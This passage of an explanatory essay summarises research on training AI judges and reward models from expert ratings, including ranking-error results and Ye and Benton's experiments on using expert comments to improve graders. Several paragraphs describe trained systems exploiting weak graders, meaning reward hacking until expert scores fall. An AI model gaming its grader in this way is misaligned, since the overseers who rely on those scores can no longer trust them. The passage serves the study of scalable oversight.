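The models in *TASTE* received at most some examples in the prompt. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports better results from training on expert ratings. The experts had rated critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, to predict the ratings, then measured its ranking error on critiques it hadn't seen (lower is better).

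Training on 343 critiques reduced the error in one test from 0.111 to 0.076. Longer training on only 262 critiques reduced it to 0.053. Across five tests, the shorter training closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. A small number of expert ratings can therefore improve a judge considerably, and the low scores in *TASTE* may partly reflect a lack of training.

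Most of the improvement came from recognizing very bad critiques. In one test, the original model gave 29% of the AI-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, while the trained model scored none of them that high. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just learned to give a certain phrasing low scores. But predicting a better expert would require finer distinctions among good critiques, where the improvement was smaller. The researchers also haven't trained another system to get high scores from this model, and they expect such a system to find many ways to exploit the model's weaknesses.

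### Going back to the expert

The company could keep asking its best reviewers for comments and update the reward model as its system changes, instead of predicting a better overseer. Ye and Benton tested this with the same stories and experiment plans, again using a stronger Claude model as the expert. They trained the writer against a weak grader until the expert's scores began to fall, then used the expert's written comments on new work to improve the grader.

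The version that used the fewest resources turned comments on ten samples at a time into written grading instructions. For stories, this achieved up to 35% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, compared with 8% for the original grader. For experiment plans, it did no better than the original grader. Training the grader on the expert's full comments achieved about 80% of the possible improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of it on experiment plans with 10 times fewer. Graders that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were easier to exploit, which gives the company another reason to record its reviewers' explanations.

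Even with fewer expert judgments, the cheap version used about 3,000 of them on stories, mostly to choose between grading instructions and to check whether the expert's scores had started to fall. If each judgment were a 10-hour review, they would take 30,000 hours, and with that many reviews the company would no longer need to extrapolate.

Predictions of a 10-hour reviewer's judgments might still be useful between rounds of expert feedback, because they could score the thousands of patches that nobody has time to review. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert judgments for each check on whether training had gone too far. At 10 hours each, that many judgments would take the company's reviewers 1,000 hours, and the system being trained could start exploiting errors in the predictions well before the next check.
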